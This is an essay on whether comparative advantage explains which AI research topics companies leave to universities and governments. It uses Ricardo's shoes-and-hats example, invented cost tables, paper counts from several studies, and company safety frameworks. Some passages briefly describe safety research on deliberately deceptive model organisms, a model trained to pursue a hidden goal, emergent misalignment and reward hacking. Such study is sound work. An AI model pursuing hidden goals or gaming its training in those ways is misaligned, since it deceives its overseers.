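# Comparative advantage as an explanation for the topics AI companies leave to outside researchers

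## What does comparative advantage mean when it is applied to AI research?

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when doing it means giving up less other work than it would for another producer. This can be true even if the other producer is faster at every task. Economists developed the idea to explain why countries trade, but it applies to any two parties who could divide work, including AI companies and outside researchers.

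Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a great deal about making their models behave as intended, and less about how models in use affect people, work and institutions. One explanation is that companies concentrate on the research they are best placed to do and leave societal, economic and governance questions to universities, think tanks and governments. This idea goes back at least to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of the gap in computing power between industry and academia. The paper raises several worries about industry's growing presence in AI research, but allows that it could also be beneficial if the two sides come to specialize in different kinds of work.

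### Models, compute and data

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it even more loosely, as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

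Compute means the specialized chips used to build and run AI models, along with the data centers and electricity they need. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company can use its compute to serve customers, build more capable models or do safety research, which includes alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Compute used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. Economists call the work given up in this way an opportunity cost, and the idea applies to time and money as well.

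An outside researcher is someone who studies a company's AI system without working for that company. Many outsiders reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model on the company's machines and receive its answer. They can test how the model responds to questions they choose, but they can't see what other people ask it or how those people use the answers.

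Some AI research requires usage data, the records of what people do with an AI product, from single conversations to summary statistics. The most detailed records are deployment logs, which a system produces as it runs. They include prompts, outputs, errors, safety flags and tool calls (uses of another program, such as a search engine, by the model). Aggregate data are much less detailed. They consist of counts and shares computed over many users, and they don't reveal individual conversations. The company collects all of this in the normal course of running the product. If it lets outsiders work with the data, it may ask in return for review rights, a contractual power to check, delay or change their research before publication.

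### Ricardo's principle

The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), using an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine. A footnote to the same passage is closer to the case of two research organizations because it compares two people instead of two countries. Both men can make shoes and hats, but one is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Ricardo concluded that both men gain if the better one makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

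The better man has an absolute advantage in both trades, meaning he is more productive in each. He has a comparative advantage only in shoes, where his lead is larger, and every hour he spends on hats is an hour he can't spend on shoes.

The example with countries follows the same reasoning. England needs the labor of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. On the textbook reading, Portugal gives up 80/90 (about 0.89) of that quantity of cloth to make the wine, and England gives up 120/100 (1.2). Portugal should therefore make the wine and buy its cloth from England, even though it could make the cloth with less labor than England does. Historians of economics still disagree about what Ricardo meant by these numbers. Morales Meoqui (2023), in *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers*,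 argues that they illustrate a point about relative value and that Portugal had no productivity advantage. The reasoning about shoes and hats doesn't depend on how this dispute over Ricardo's text is resolved.

Ruffin, in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, stresses a rule from the nineteenth-century economist John Elliot Cairnes that one should compare the costs of the two goods within each country, not the cost of one good across countries. Writing about AI often doesn't make the full comparison. For instance, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* says that AI's need for huge datasets and specialized hardware has shifted "the comparative advantage away from universities". Universities may well find frontier research harder to afford than they once did, but showing a shift in comparative advantage also requires knowing what universities and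 companies would each spend on some other kind of research, such as research on jobs.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. The unit is the researcher-month, which is one researcher's work for one month. Both organizations can use the same data.

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one alignment result | 2 months | 10 months |
| Cost of one labor-market study | 4 months | 5 months |
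| Alignment results given up for one labor-market study | 2 | 0.5 |

The company is faster at both tasks, but it is five times as fast at alignment and only slightly faster at the labor study. Its staff could produce two alignment results in the four months a labor study takes them, while the university's staff could produce only half of one in the five months they need. So the university should do the labor study. If the company drops one labor study and the university picks it up, the number of labor studies stays the same and the number of alignment results rises by one and a half.

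Now suppose the study depends on records of how workers use the company's chatbot, and the company does not share them. The university has to find a substitute, perhaps by running surveys or recruiting volunteers to share their chat histories. Its study now takes more than five months, and the university gives up another alignment result for every extra ten months.

| University's cost for the labor study | Alignment results the university gives up | Net change in alignment results if the university does the study instead of the company |
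|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| 20 months | 2 | 0 |
| 30 months | 3 | −1 |

At 20 months, the university gives up exactly as much as the company would, so neither has the advantage. Above 20 months, the company has it. The threshold is the university's time for an alignment result multiplied by the ratio of the company's times for the two kinds of result, here 10 × 4/2 = 20.

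Ricardo recognized that trade patterns can change in this way. He wrote that if England discovered a better process for making wine, it would stop importing wine from Portugal, and that with a large enough improvement the two countries might even switch industries. Changes inside an AI company can also shift the threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that AI models can do AI research. If a company's own models cut the time needed for an alignment result from two months to one, while a labor study still took four, the threshold would double to 40. If the models sped up both kinds of work equally, the threshold would stay at 20.

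Comparative advantage depends partly on access to data. A company cannot justify leaving a topic to a university by saying that the university would give up little other research to study it, while withholding the data that would make this true.

Sharing also takes the company time, because someone there has to prepare the records, strip out personal details and answer questions. In the example, leaving the study to a university with full access saves the company four months, and the half alignment result that the university gives up would take the company one month to replace. Sharing is therefore better than doing the study in-house as long as it takes the company less than three months of work. This work corresponds to transport costs in trade theory. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) describes a version of the model in which some goods aren't traded because the two countries' costs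 differ too little to cover shipping.

### What the argument needs

The argument holds only under certain conditions:

- **Staff can move between tasks.** The months saved on a labor study become alignment results only if the same people can do both kinds of work, and Ricardo himself, in a passage quoted by Keen, in *The Deliberate Deception in Ricardo's Defence of Comparative Advantage*, conceded that machinery built for one manufacture often cannot serve another.
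- **Inputs are shared.** The company gives outsiders enough data and model access to keep their costs below the threshold.
- **Someone does take up the topic.** A university with the lower opportunity cost still needs the money, the people and the wish to do the study.
- **Private value matches social value.** What the company stands to gain or lose from a piece of research is roughly what the public stands to gain or lose.

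Defenders of free trade accept that such conditions can fail. In a 1996 essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), the economist Paul Krugman listed external economies (benefits that spill over to others) and imperfect competition among the reasons the gains from trade may not come as easily as in the simplest model.

There may also be too few outsiders willing to do the research. In the standard model, as Deardorff explains, both countries specialize completely only if each can make roughly as much of its own good as the world wants. If one country is too small for that, the larger one makes both goods. By analogy, if universities can't produce all the labor-market research that people need, comparative advantage gives companies no reason to leave all of it to them. Companies that followed comparative advantage would do mostly alignment research and some societal research.

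Societal research also consists of many goods rather than one. When two countries can produce many goods, Deardorff ranks the goods by the ratio of the two countries' costs, and each country produces those at its own end of the ranking. Research topics could be ranked in a similar way. A study of public job advertisements would probably be near the outsiders' end, and a study of what people confide to a chatbot would probably be nearer the company's.

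The analogy with countries is weakest on mobility, because AI researchers do leave universities for companies. Ricardo assumed that labor and capital mostly stay in their own country, and Ruffin counts 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of the principle as dealing with that assumption. Without it, Ricardo said, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Similarly, if the company in the example could hire without limit, it would do everything itself, since it is faster at everything. In practice hiring has limits, and Ruffin notes later work by Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones in which the principle still holds when capital can cross borders and labor can't. The comparison therefore still makes sense for the staff each organization has at a given time, but it would have to be redone as people change jobs.

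### Explaining a choice and justifying it

People use comparative advantage both to explain why companies study what they study and to defend the result. This involves three separate claims: that companies and outsiders divide the topics in this way, that comparative advantage is the reason, and that the division is good for the public. Ricardo moved from explanation to praise when he wrote that, under perfectly free commerce, each country puts its capital and labor where they benefit it most, and that this pursuit of individual advantage is "admirably connected with the universal good of the whole". Whether that connection holds for research depends on the conditions above.

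Comparative advantage could be false as an explanation. When challenged to name a claim in social science that was both true and nontrivial, the economist Paul Samuelson chose Ricardo's theory. Costinot and Donaldson (2012), in *Ricardo's Theory of Comparative Advantage*, point out that "true" here means mathematically correct, which doesn't establish that the theory fits the world. To test whether it does, they used data on the productivity of 1.6 million parcels of land in 55 countries for 17 crops. Researchers can use such data to predict what each place should grow, then compare the prediction with what farmers produce.

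A company's list of publications isn't enough to tell whether comparative advantage explains the topics missing from it. The list includes only the studies the company chose to publish, and it doesn't show what the company would have given up to do the missing ones. A gap could be due to specialization, where the company leaves a topic to others because they can study it at a lower opportunity cost, or to avoidance, where it leaves the topic alone because the findings could hurt the company.

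The two may also be hard to tell apart from inside a company. If managers in the invented example expect a labor study to bring bad press, and would give six researcher-months to avoid it, they would count the study as ten months of work instead of four, or five alignment results instead of two. They would then prefer to do the study themselves only if the university needed more than 50 months, up from 20. If the university, lacking the data, would need 30 months, the managers can sincerely conclude that the university should do the study. But the public loses nothing when a company is embarrassed, so its threshold is still 20 months, and it is still better off if the company does the study. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence, made a related point about privacy and fairness in 2021, which was that companies that want to keep their customers have strong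 incentives to act, but that such incentives need not line up with the desire to get it right.

A company's motive for leaving a topic to outside researchers doesn't determine whether the public benefits. A company might leave labor studies to universities purely because universities give up less to do them, and the public would still be worse off if no university took them up. Or a company might drop the topic out of fear, and the work might then go to economists who give up less to do it and whom readers have more reason to trust.

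## Which topics do AI companies study, and which do they leave to others?

AI companies publish mostly on how models behave before release and much less on what happens once people use them. Leading universities show a similar pattern, at least in research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The most detailed evidence comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). A peer-reviewed version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026, *IEEE Access*) has the same totals. The figures by topic come from the 2025 preprint.

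### The count of 9,439 papers

Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most of them by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "transformer" (the type of neural network behind most language models). OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers and didn't include work that companies post only on their own websites, so the team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from those companies' sites.

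To find the papers on safety and reliability, they first kept any that used at least one of 23 terms, such as "risk", "bias" and "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper belonged, which cut the set to 1,178. They also had a model sort these papers into eight categories using their titles and abstracts.

Many AI papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. On this measure, the universities wrote 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. About one in eight university papers and one in six company papers dealt with safety or reliability, so the companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published work to this broad area.

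Within safety and reliability, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Most of the testing research concerned models before release. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use, and the split was similar for universities and companies. The clearest division of labor was in ethics and bias, which includes research on errors that affect one race or income group more than others. They report that only academics now give this topic attention.

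They also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to eight areas where deployed models could do serious harm. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Risk area | Academic papers | Company papers | Share of academic output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
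| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behavior (such as persuasion and addictive features) | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commerce (such as advertising and hiring) | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure (such as audits and standards) | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues report totals of 217 academic papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of each group's output, respectively. The rows add up to slightly more, perhaps because some papers fall under two headings. For medicine, the preprint's text gives 57 academic papers, but its table gives 53.

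### Outsiders have barely specialized

If universities specialized in the topics that companies leave, the difference should be much larger than 6% versus 4%. The universities wrote 70% of all the papers in the sample and 76% of those in the high-risk areas. At the companies' rate, they would have written about 157 papers in these areas instead of 217. The extra 60, spread over six universities and more than five years, come to about two papers per university per year.

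In the sample, 94% of university papers were about something other than AI in use, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of comparative advantage. If universities had the advantage in studying AI in use but were too few to cover it all, they would specialize in it almost completely, like the smaller country in Deardorff's model. A university isn't a single producer, and a professor of machine learning can't easily become an expert on hospitals, but one would still expect universities to study AI in use more than this.

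The areas also differ in ways the totals don't show. Universities gave misinformation almost three times the share of their output that companies did, and medicine two and a half times. But companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did. Accuracy is also the area companies have the clearest commercial reason to study, since a chatbot that makes things up is a worse product. The other seven areas together make up about 5.4% of academic output and 3.0% of company output. That looks more like specialization than the totals do, though still a modest amount of it.

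AI companies and universities devoted nearly the same share of their research to behavioral risks. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the 22 papers on these risks covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The companies' six papers had 581 citations in total, compared with 198 for the universities' 16. This may partly reflect the companies' prominence, since their papers get more citations in general (an average of 78 in the sample, compared with 22 for academic papers).

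The 4% in the study's main result is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the group that did the research, overstates the result by treating the remaining 96% as a share of safety research. It claims that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release.

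### Why universities might look so much like companies

Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on missing data. Companies keep detailed records of how their models behave in use, while outsiders rely on press reports of incidents and a few limited collections of chats. If so, universities might have the comparative advantage only with full access to that data, as in the worked example of the labor study.

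The results by area fit this explanation fairly well. Universities did most of their extra work on misinformation and medicine, where researchers can often set up their own tests or work with a hospital. They gave no more attention than companies to persuasion and addictive design, where much depends on how people respond over weeks of use. The explanation fits disclosure less well. Research on standards and audits often needs fewer private records, but universities gave it no larger a share of their work than companies did.

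Academics may also have their own reasons to follow the companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that industry's money, computing power and hiring have pulled academic research in its direction, so that much of it examines or improves what companies have already built. They add that the pressure to publish favors problems with ready-made datasets and quick results. That pressure could make a chatbot's insults, which appear in a single reply, more attractive to study than growing dependence, which may show only across many conversations. They concede that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

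*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a shift in what academics study and links it to money. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defense academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. According to the paper, universities should in principle study questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. If universities are following industry instead, a company can't assume that they will study the topics it drops.

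Some of the similarity could come from the search terms. Strauss and colleagues' list for behavior contains "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), "addictive" and "persuasion", but not "loneliness", "companionship" or "dependence". None of the eight lists covers wages, schools or elections, so the study has no figures for several of the topics that companies supposedly leave to others. The lists also match papers that have little to do with risk. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones also counted as safety research, and many of the rest may describe uses of AI in banks or hospitals. The behavior list also includes "reward hacking" (a model's exploitation of flaws in how its training is scored), which is usually a topic in alignment.

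The sample may also miss many of the relevant outsiders. An economist, lawyer or sociologist who writes about "artificial intelligence" or "automation" without using any of the terms for language models wouldn't turn up in the search, even though OpenAlex covers all disciplines and the study describes no filter for computer science. The team chose its six universities for their contributions to AI research and left out think tanks, government bodies and every university outside the United States. The search term "transformer" may also have picked up engineering papers about electrical transformers, which would make the academic share look smaller than it is.

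### Newer counts and other subjects

Chalkidis and Søgaard made a more recent count of a narrower subject. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing because an AI system does the work. They didn't separate company authors from academic ones.

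They also searched technical reports and similar documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. The companies' priorities resembled those of the conferences. Both gave much more attention to discrimination, factual errors and malicious use than to the effects of relying on AI.

Yet Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that deskilling and addiction have received considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media. The outsiders who took up these topics may publish in places that a count of AI conference papers leaves out. In that case, the main division would be between technical AI research and other disciplines, with university computer scientists on the same side as the companies. Comparative advantage could still explain this division, but the advantage would belong to psychologists and economists, not to universities as a whole.

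Outsiders do most of the research on the companies' own conduct. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on how companies try to make AI fair, safe and accountable. Academics took part in 87% of them, and people from industry in about 20%. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 21 in 2022. Most of this research relies on conversations with the companies' employees, and few studies run experiments or observe the employees' work directly.

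Universities may have an advantage in research on people. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts said companies and nonprofits lack the formal ethics review that such research needs, which hinders riskier studies. Universities usually have review boards already. This makes it more surprising that the six universities published only 16 papers on behavioral risks in five years.

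Broad categories can also hide a division of labor within a topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found ties to industry in 49% of the published research it examined. The ties were especially common in studies of how people share misinformation and sparse in studies of platform dynamics, which are more likely to reveal harms from the platforms themselves. A count like that of Strauss and colleagues could put both kinds of study under "misinformation". Without finer categories, it wouldn't show whether a company that published plenty on the subject had left the effects of its own design choices to others. Ties to industry are a looser measure than company authorship, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

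### Incentives inside companies' safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an earlier count of the kinds of safety research companies choose. It covers 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Papers were included if they appeared on a company's website or their first author worked at one of the companies. The study leaves out research on systems already in use, so it can't show whether companies neglect societal questions. But it offers an explanation of why companies prefer some topics to others, and it makes forecasts that later research can test.

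| Type of research | What it involves | Share of papers | Forecast for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgments of their answers | 39% | Continued work |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 24% | Continued work |
| Robustness | Making models reliable on unusual inputs | 13% | Continued work |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% | Continued work |
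| Power-seeking | Studying whether models try to gain resources or influence | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Making models report what they "believe" | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Finding safer alternatives to current methods of building AI | 3% | Neglect |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Building models with a known flaw in order to study it | 1% | Neglect |
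| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0% | Neglect |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 0% | Some growth |

Delaney and colleagues based the forecasts partly on three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. All three favor research on human feedback, which makes chatbots less likely to offend people, helps keep them from producing prohibited content, and makes them more helpful to customers. Companies have much less incentive to study model organisms, such as deliberately deceptive models. Publicity about such a model could alarm the public, and the findings could strengthen the case for regulation. A company that demonstrably knew about a danger might also be easier to hold liable if something went wrong.

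Companies have a weak incentive to study multi-agent safety because it may be unclear which company's system caused a failure. Safety by design would do little to improve the products they already sell. Delaney and colleagues left the values of employees and founders out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect which topics companies choose.

These incentives are different from comparative advantage, which fits one result poorly. Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because the research doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. Yet nearly a quarter of the companies' papers were on this topic, most of them from Anthropic. Being well suited to a task isn't quite the same as having a comparative advantage in it, which means giving up less to do it, but the example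 shows that companies don't leave a topic alone just because academics could do it well.

There doesn't seem to be a published recount for 2025 and 2026, so individual papers are the only way to check the forecasts. The forecast about model organisms looks wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams try to discover it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from the same year, studied models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for some of this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue with it even against the company's incentives, but OpenAI's paper is harder to explain that way.

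The forecast about multi-agent safety was more accurate at first. Strauss and colleagues found little company research on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) up to March 2025, despite a boom in products that use them. But later that year, Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which deals with risks from large groups of cooperating agents. The original figure of 0% was also somewhat misleading, since Delaney and colleagues knew of relevant DeepMind research that fell outside their search. The forecast about safety by design has probably held, because the leading companies' main models still rely on deep learning, which much of this research aims to replace.

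A handful of papers is too few to show how the shares have changed. But the papers on model organisms are evidence against the idea that companies avoid every topic whose findings could invite regulation or bad press.

### What counts of papers miss

A count of companies' research depends on how the papers are found and what counts as a paper. Arthur Conmy, commenting on a forum post about the study by Delaney and colleagues (Stein-Perlman 2024, *IAPS*), wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search keywords in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. He had also let each company decide what to call a paper, so some short research updates from Anthropic were included while similar posts from Google DeepMind were not.

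Adding the three papers that Conmy listed first would raise interpretability's overall share only slightly, from 24% to about 27%. A few added papers could change comparisons between companies more, because each company has only a few papers on most topics.

Stein-Perlman himself objects that a count ignores how good the papers are. It also ignores how much work they took, since a short blog post and a year-long experiment each count as one publication, even though the company gave up far more other research to do the experiment. Strauss and colleagues included research posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe tests of a new model. Companies publish some of their work on persuasion in system cards, so the count of six company papers on behavior may be too low.

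Unpublished research is a bigger problem, because a company that stops publishing on a topic looks the same in a count of papers as one that stops studying it. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep safety work private. Competitors could use some of it to improve their own models, a paper on defending against attacks may help attackers, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep one at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was slowing its releases to protect its competitive position.

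In 2025, after users complained that an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the AI Disclosures Project that it was already researching issues such as emotional reliance, but that this work wasn't yet part of its process for releasing models. Someone counting publications could easily have concluded that OpenAI wasn't studying these issues.

Companies can also withhold findings that make them look bad, as the AI Disclosures Project says Facebook did with internal research on how its algorithms affected users. The low counts are therefore good evidence that companies publish little about how their models affect people, but much weaker evidence that they know little about it.

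## What is the case for leaving societal questions to outsiders?

There are four main arguments for leaving societal questions to outsiders. First, companies have the models and computing power that some safety research requires. Second, many societal questions require training, public mandates and legal powers that outsiders have. Third, people have more reason to trust findings about a product when the researcher doesn't work for the seller. Fourth, governments and charities get more for their money when they fund research that companies have little incentive to do. Only the first two concern who can do the research at a lower cost.

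### Safety research that needs frontier models

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a major reason for the company to exist is that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. The most serious dangers may appear only in models of nearly human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them could show it. A footnote adds that API access isn't enough, because researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or train it further have to develop frontier models in-house.

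Few outsiders could do that. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) estimate that companies have more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips bought or on order | 300 (Princeton), 384 (Harvard), 600 (UT Austin) | 350,000 (Meta), 1.8 million (Microsoft's target for the end of 2024) |
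| Chips available to one researcher | Typically 1 to 8 | Sometimes thousands |
| Notable AI models produced in 2023 | 15 | 51 |
| Yearly pay | $113,000 (average computer science professor) | $335,000 (AI research scientist at a company such as Meta) |

In 2011, new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry. By 2020, nearly 70% went into industry. All of these figures are now dated. The two pay figures also aren't quite comparable, since one is total compensation at high-paying companies and the other is an average over all computer science professors.

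A thousandfold lead in compute gives AI companies an absolute advantage in any work that needs compute. It gives them a comparative advantage in frontier safety research only if their lead in societal research is smaller, as it probably is in much of that field. An economist can match job advertisements to wage records on an ordinary computer, and a sociologist can interview teachers without special chips. Of the four arguments, the one from compute is therefore the closest to Ricardo's reasoning, though it is weaker for studies that need a company's own records.

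The argument also covers only part of safety research, because some of that research uses small models. Anthropic describes building small model organisms, such as deceptive models, and says it doesn't plan to do this with models able to do serious harm. Some of its early success in interpretability came from small language models too. Outsiders could do a good share of this work, though Anthropic can reply that somebody still has to find out whether the results hold in larger models.

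Access to frontier models is expensive to keep. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, warns that the company's safety work depends in large part on frontier technology, and that the company could fall behind by failing to get enough compute, botching a major training run or missing a change in methods. A comparison of research costs with universities should include the cost of building frontier models if a company builds them in order to study their safety, but the safety research adds much less to the company's costs if it would build them anyway.

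Anthropic doesn't conclude from this that it should leave societal questions to outsiders. *Core views* calls evaluating the societal impact of the company's work "a key pillar of our research". It says that if alignment proves easy, both "AI labs and third parties" will have to do a great deal of research on harms such as those from widespread automation. Anthropic may then shift some effort toward helping policymakers. This is reasoning about opportunity cost, since a company with less alignment research left to do gives up less by studying society. Anthropic later extended its argument about access to some societal questions.

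### What it costs to hire an economist

The compute gap explains why an alignment researcher might want to work at a company, but not why the company couldn't also hire a labor economist. In the worked example, the same staff could do either kind of research. In practice, few labor economists could do alignment research, so hiring one doesn't take anyone away from alignment research. The opportunity cost is whatever else the company would have bought with the money it spends on the economist.

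By the figures from Klyman and colleagues, ten researchers at $335,000 a year would cost $3.35 million, less than 2% of the nearly $200 million in computing resources that Google needed to develop its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. The same money might have paid for ten more alignment researchers, but only if ten good ones were available. Otherwise, the economists' pay might come out of the marketing budget or the budget for the next model.

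Defenders of this division of labor have two replies. The first is that a societal study needs engineers as well as economists, and the engineers who prepare the usage data could often be doing safety research instead. That is a real drawback of doing the study in-house, but sharing the data with outsiders would also take much of that engineering time.

The better argument for leaving societal questions to outsiders is that an economist who joins an AI company usually leaves another job, so society loses the research she would have done there. Companies that pay three times as much can outbid most other employers for staff, and a wave of hiring could leave fewer economists who are free to criticize them. But this is a reason for companies to support outside economists with data and perhaps money, not to avoid the topic themselves.

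OpenAI, for one, had an economic research team in 2024 that was about to move under a new chief economist, according to Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Such teams show that a company can do both kinds of research at once, though not how much of each would be best.

### Disciplines, mandates and legal powers

An AI company can publish a study of unemployment, but changing unemployment insurance is up to governments. Governments can also survey people who use a competitor's chatbot or none at all, and they can compel companies to produce records. Universities have departments of economists, psychologists and lawyers.

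Google DeepMind gives a reason of this kind for limiting its own research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the company's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They exclude "structural risks" from its scope. These are harms that arise from many people, organizations or AI systems acting together, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls. They explain that each of these risks often needs its own approach, and that they are "much harder for an AI developer to address" because they often require "new norms or institutions".

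This is a good reason for a developer not to promise a remedy, but a weaker reason not to study the problem. A company that can't create an institution may still be well placed to measure the harm that institution would address. Shah and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and one paper doesn't have to cover a company's whole research agenda. They also say that some of their technical work would help with structural risks. For instance, if developers can train a model to meet any target, regulators can set targets that are hard to write as precise rules.

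OpenAI drew a different line in April 2025, when it revised the rules by which it decides which dangerous abilities to track most closely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
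- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Slow harms do not easily meet this standard. Job losses could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would probably build up over years, and governments could respond. Dependence on chatbots might make millions of people slightly worse off without gravely injuring many of them. OpenAI set the standard high so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and it says its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

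When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, it removed persuasion from the tracked risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore kept some responsibility for the problem, but these measures mostly set and enforce rules, and they wouldn't necessarily show how ordinary conversations with a chatbot change people's opinions.

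Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the most serious level of persuasion in the framework's first version, content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model with that ability could do harm soon after its release, and its developer would be the first able to test for it, so the company's research is just as necessary even if the public also has to respond.

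In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose table of contents lists "harmful manipulation" next to loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it. Lawmakers probably influenced the inclusion of manipulation in the new document. If so, their powers mattered, as the argument predicts, but they used those powers to give the company more work on the subject rather than to relieve it of that work.

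### What firms and universities do well

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) is the classic answer to which research belongs in firms and which in universities. A firm pays for research when it expects to profit from the results. Much of the benefit of basic research goes to other people, so firms do less of it than society would want.

The same reasoning applies to many studies of AI and society. Suppose a study of how chatbots affect clerical jobs would cost an AI company $1 million and a university $2 million. The findings would be worth $300,000 to the company and $5 million to everyone, including workers, schools and governments. The company won't do the study, even if it has nothing to hide. The public gains $3 million if it pays the university, but it would gain $4 million if it could pay or require the company to do the same work equally well.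 Nelson's argument implies that someone other than the company may have to pay for the research, but not that someone else should do it.

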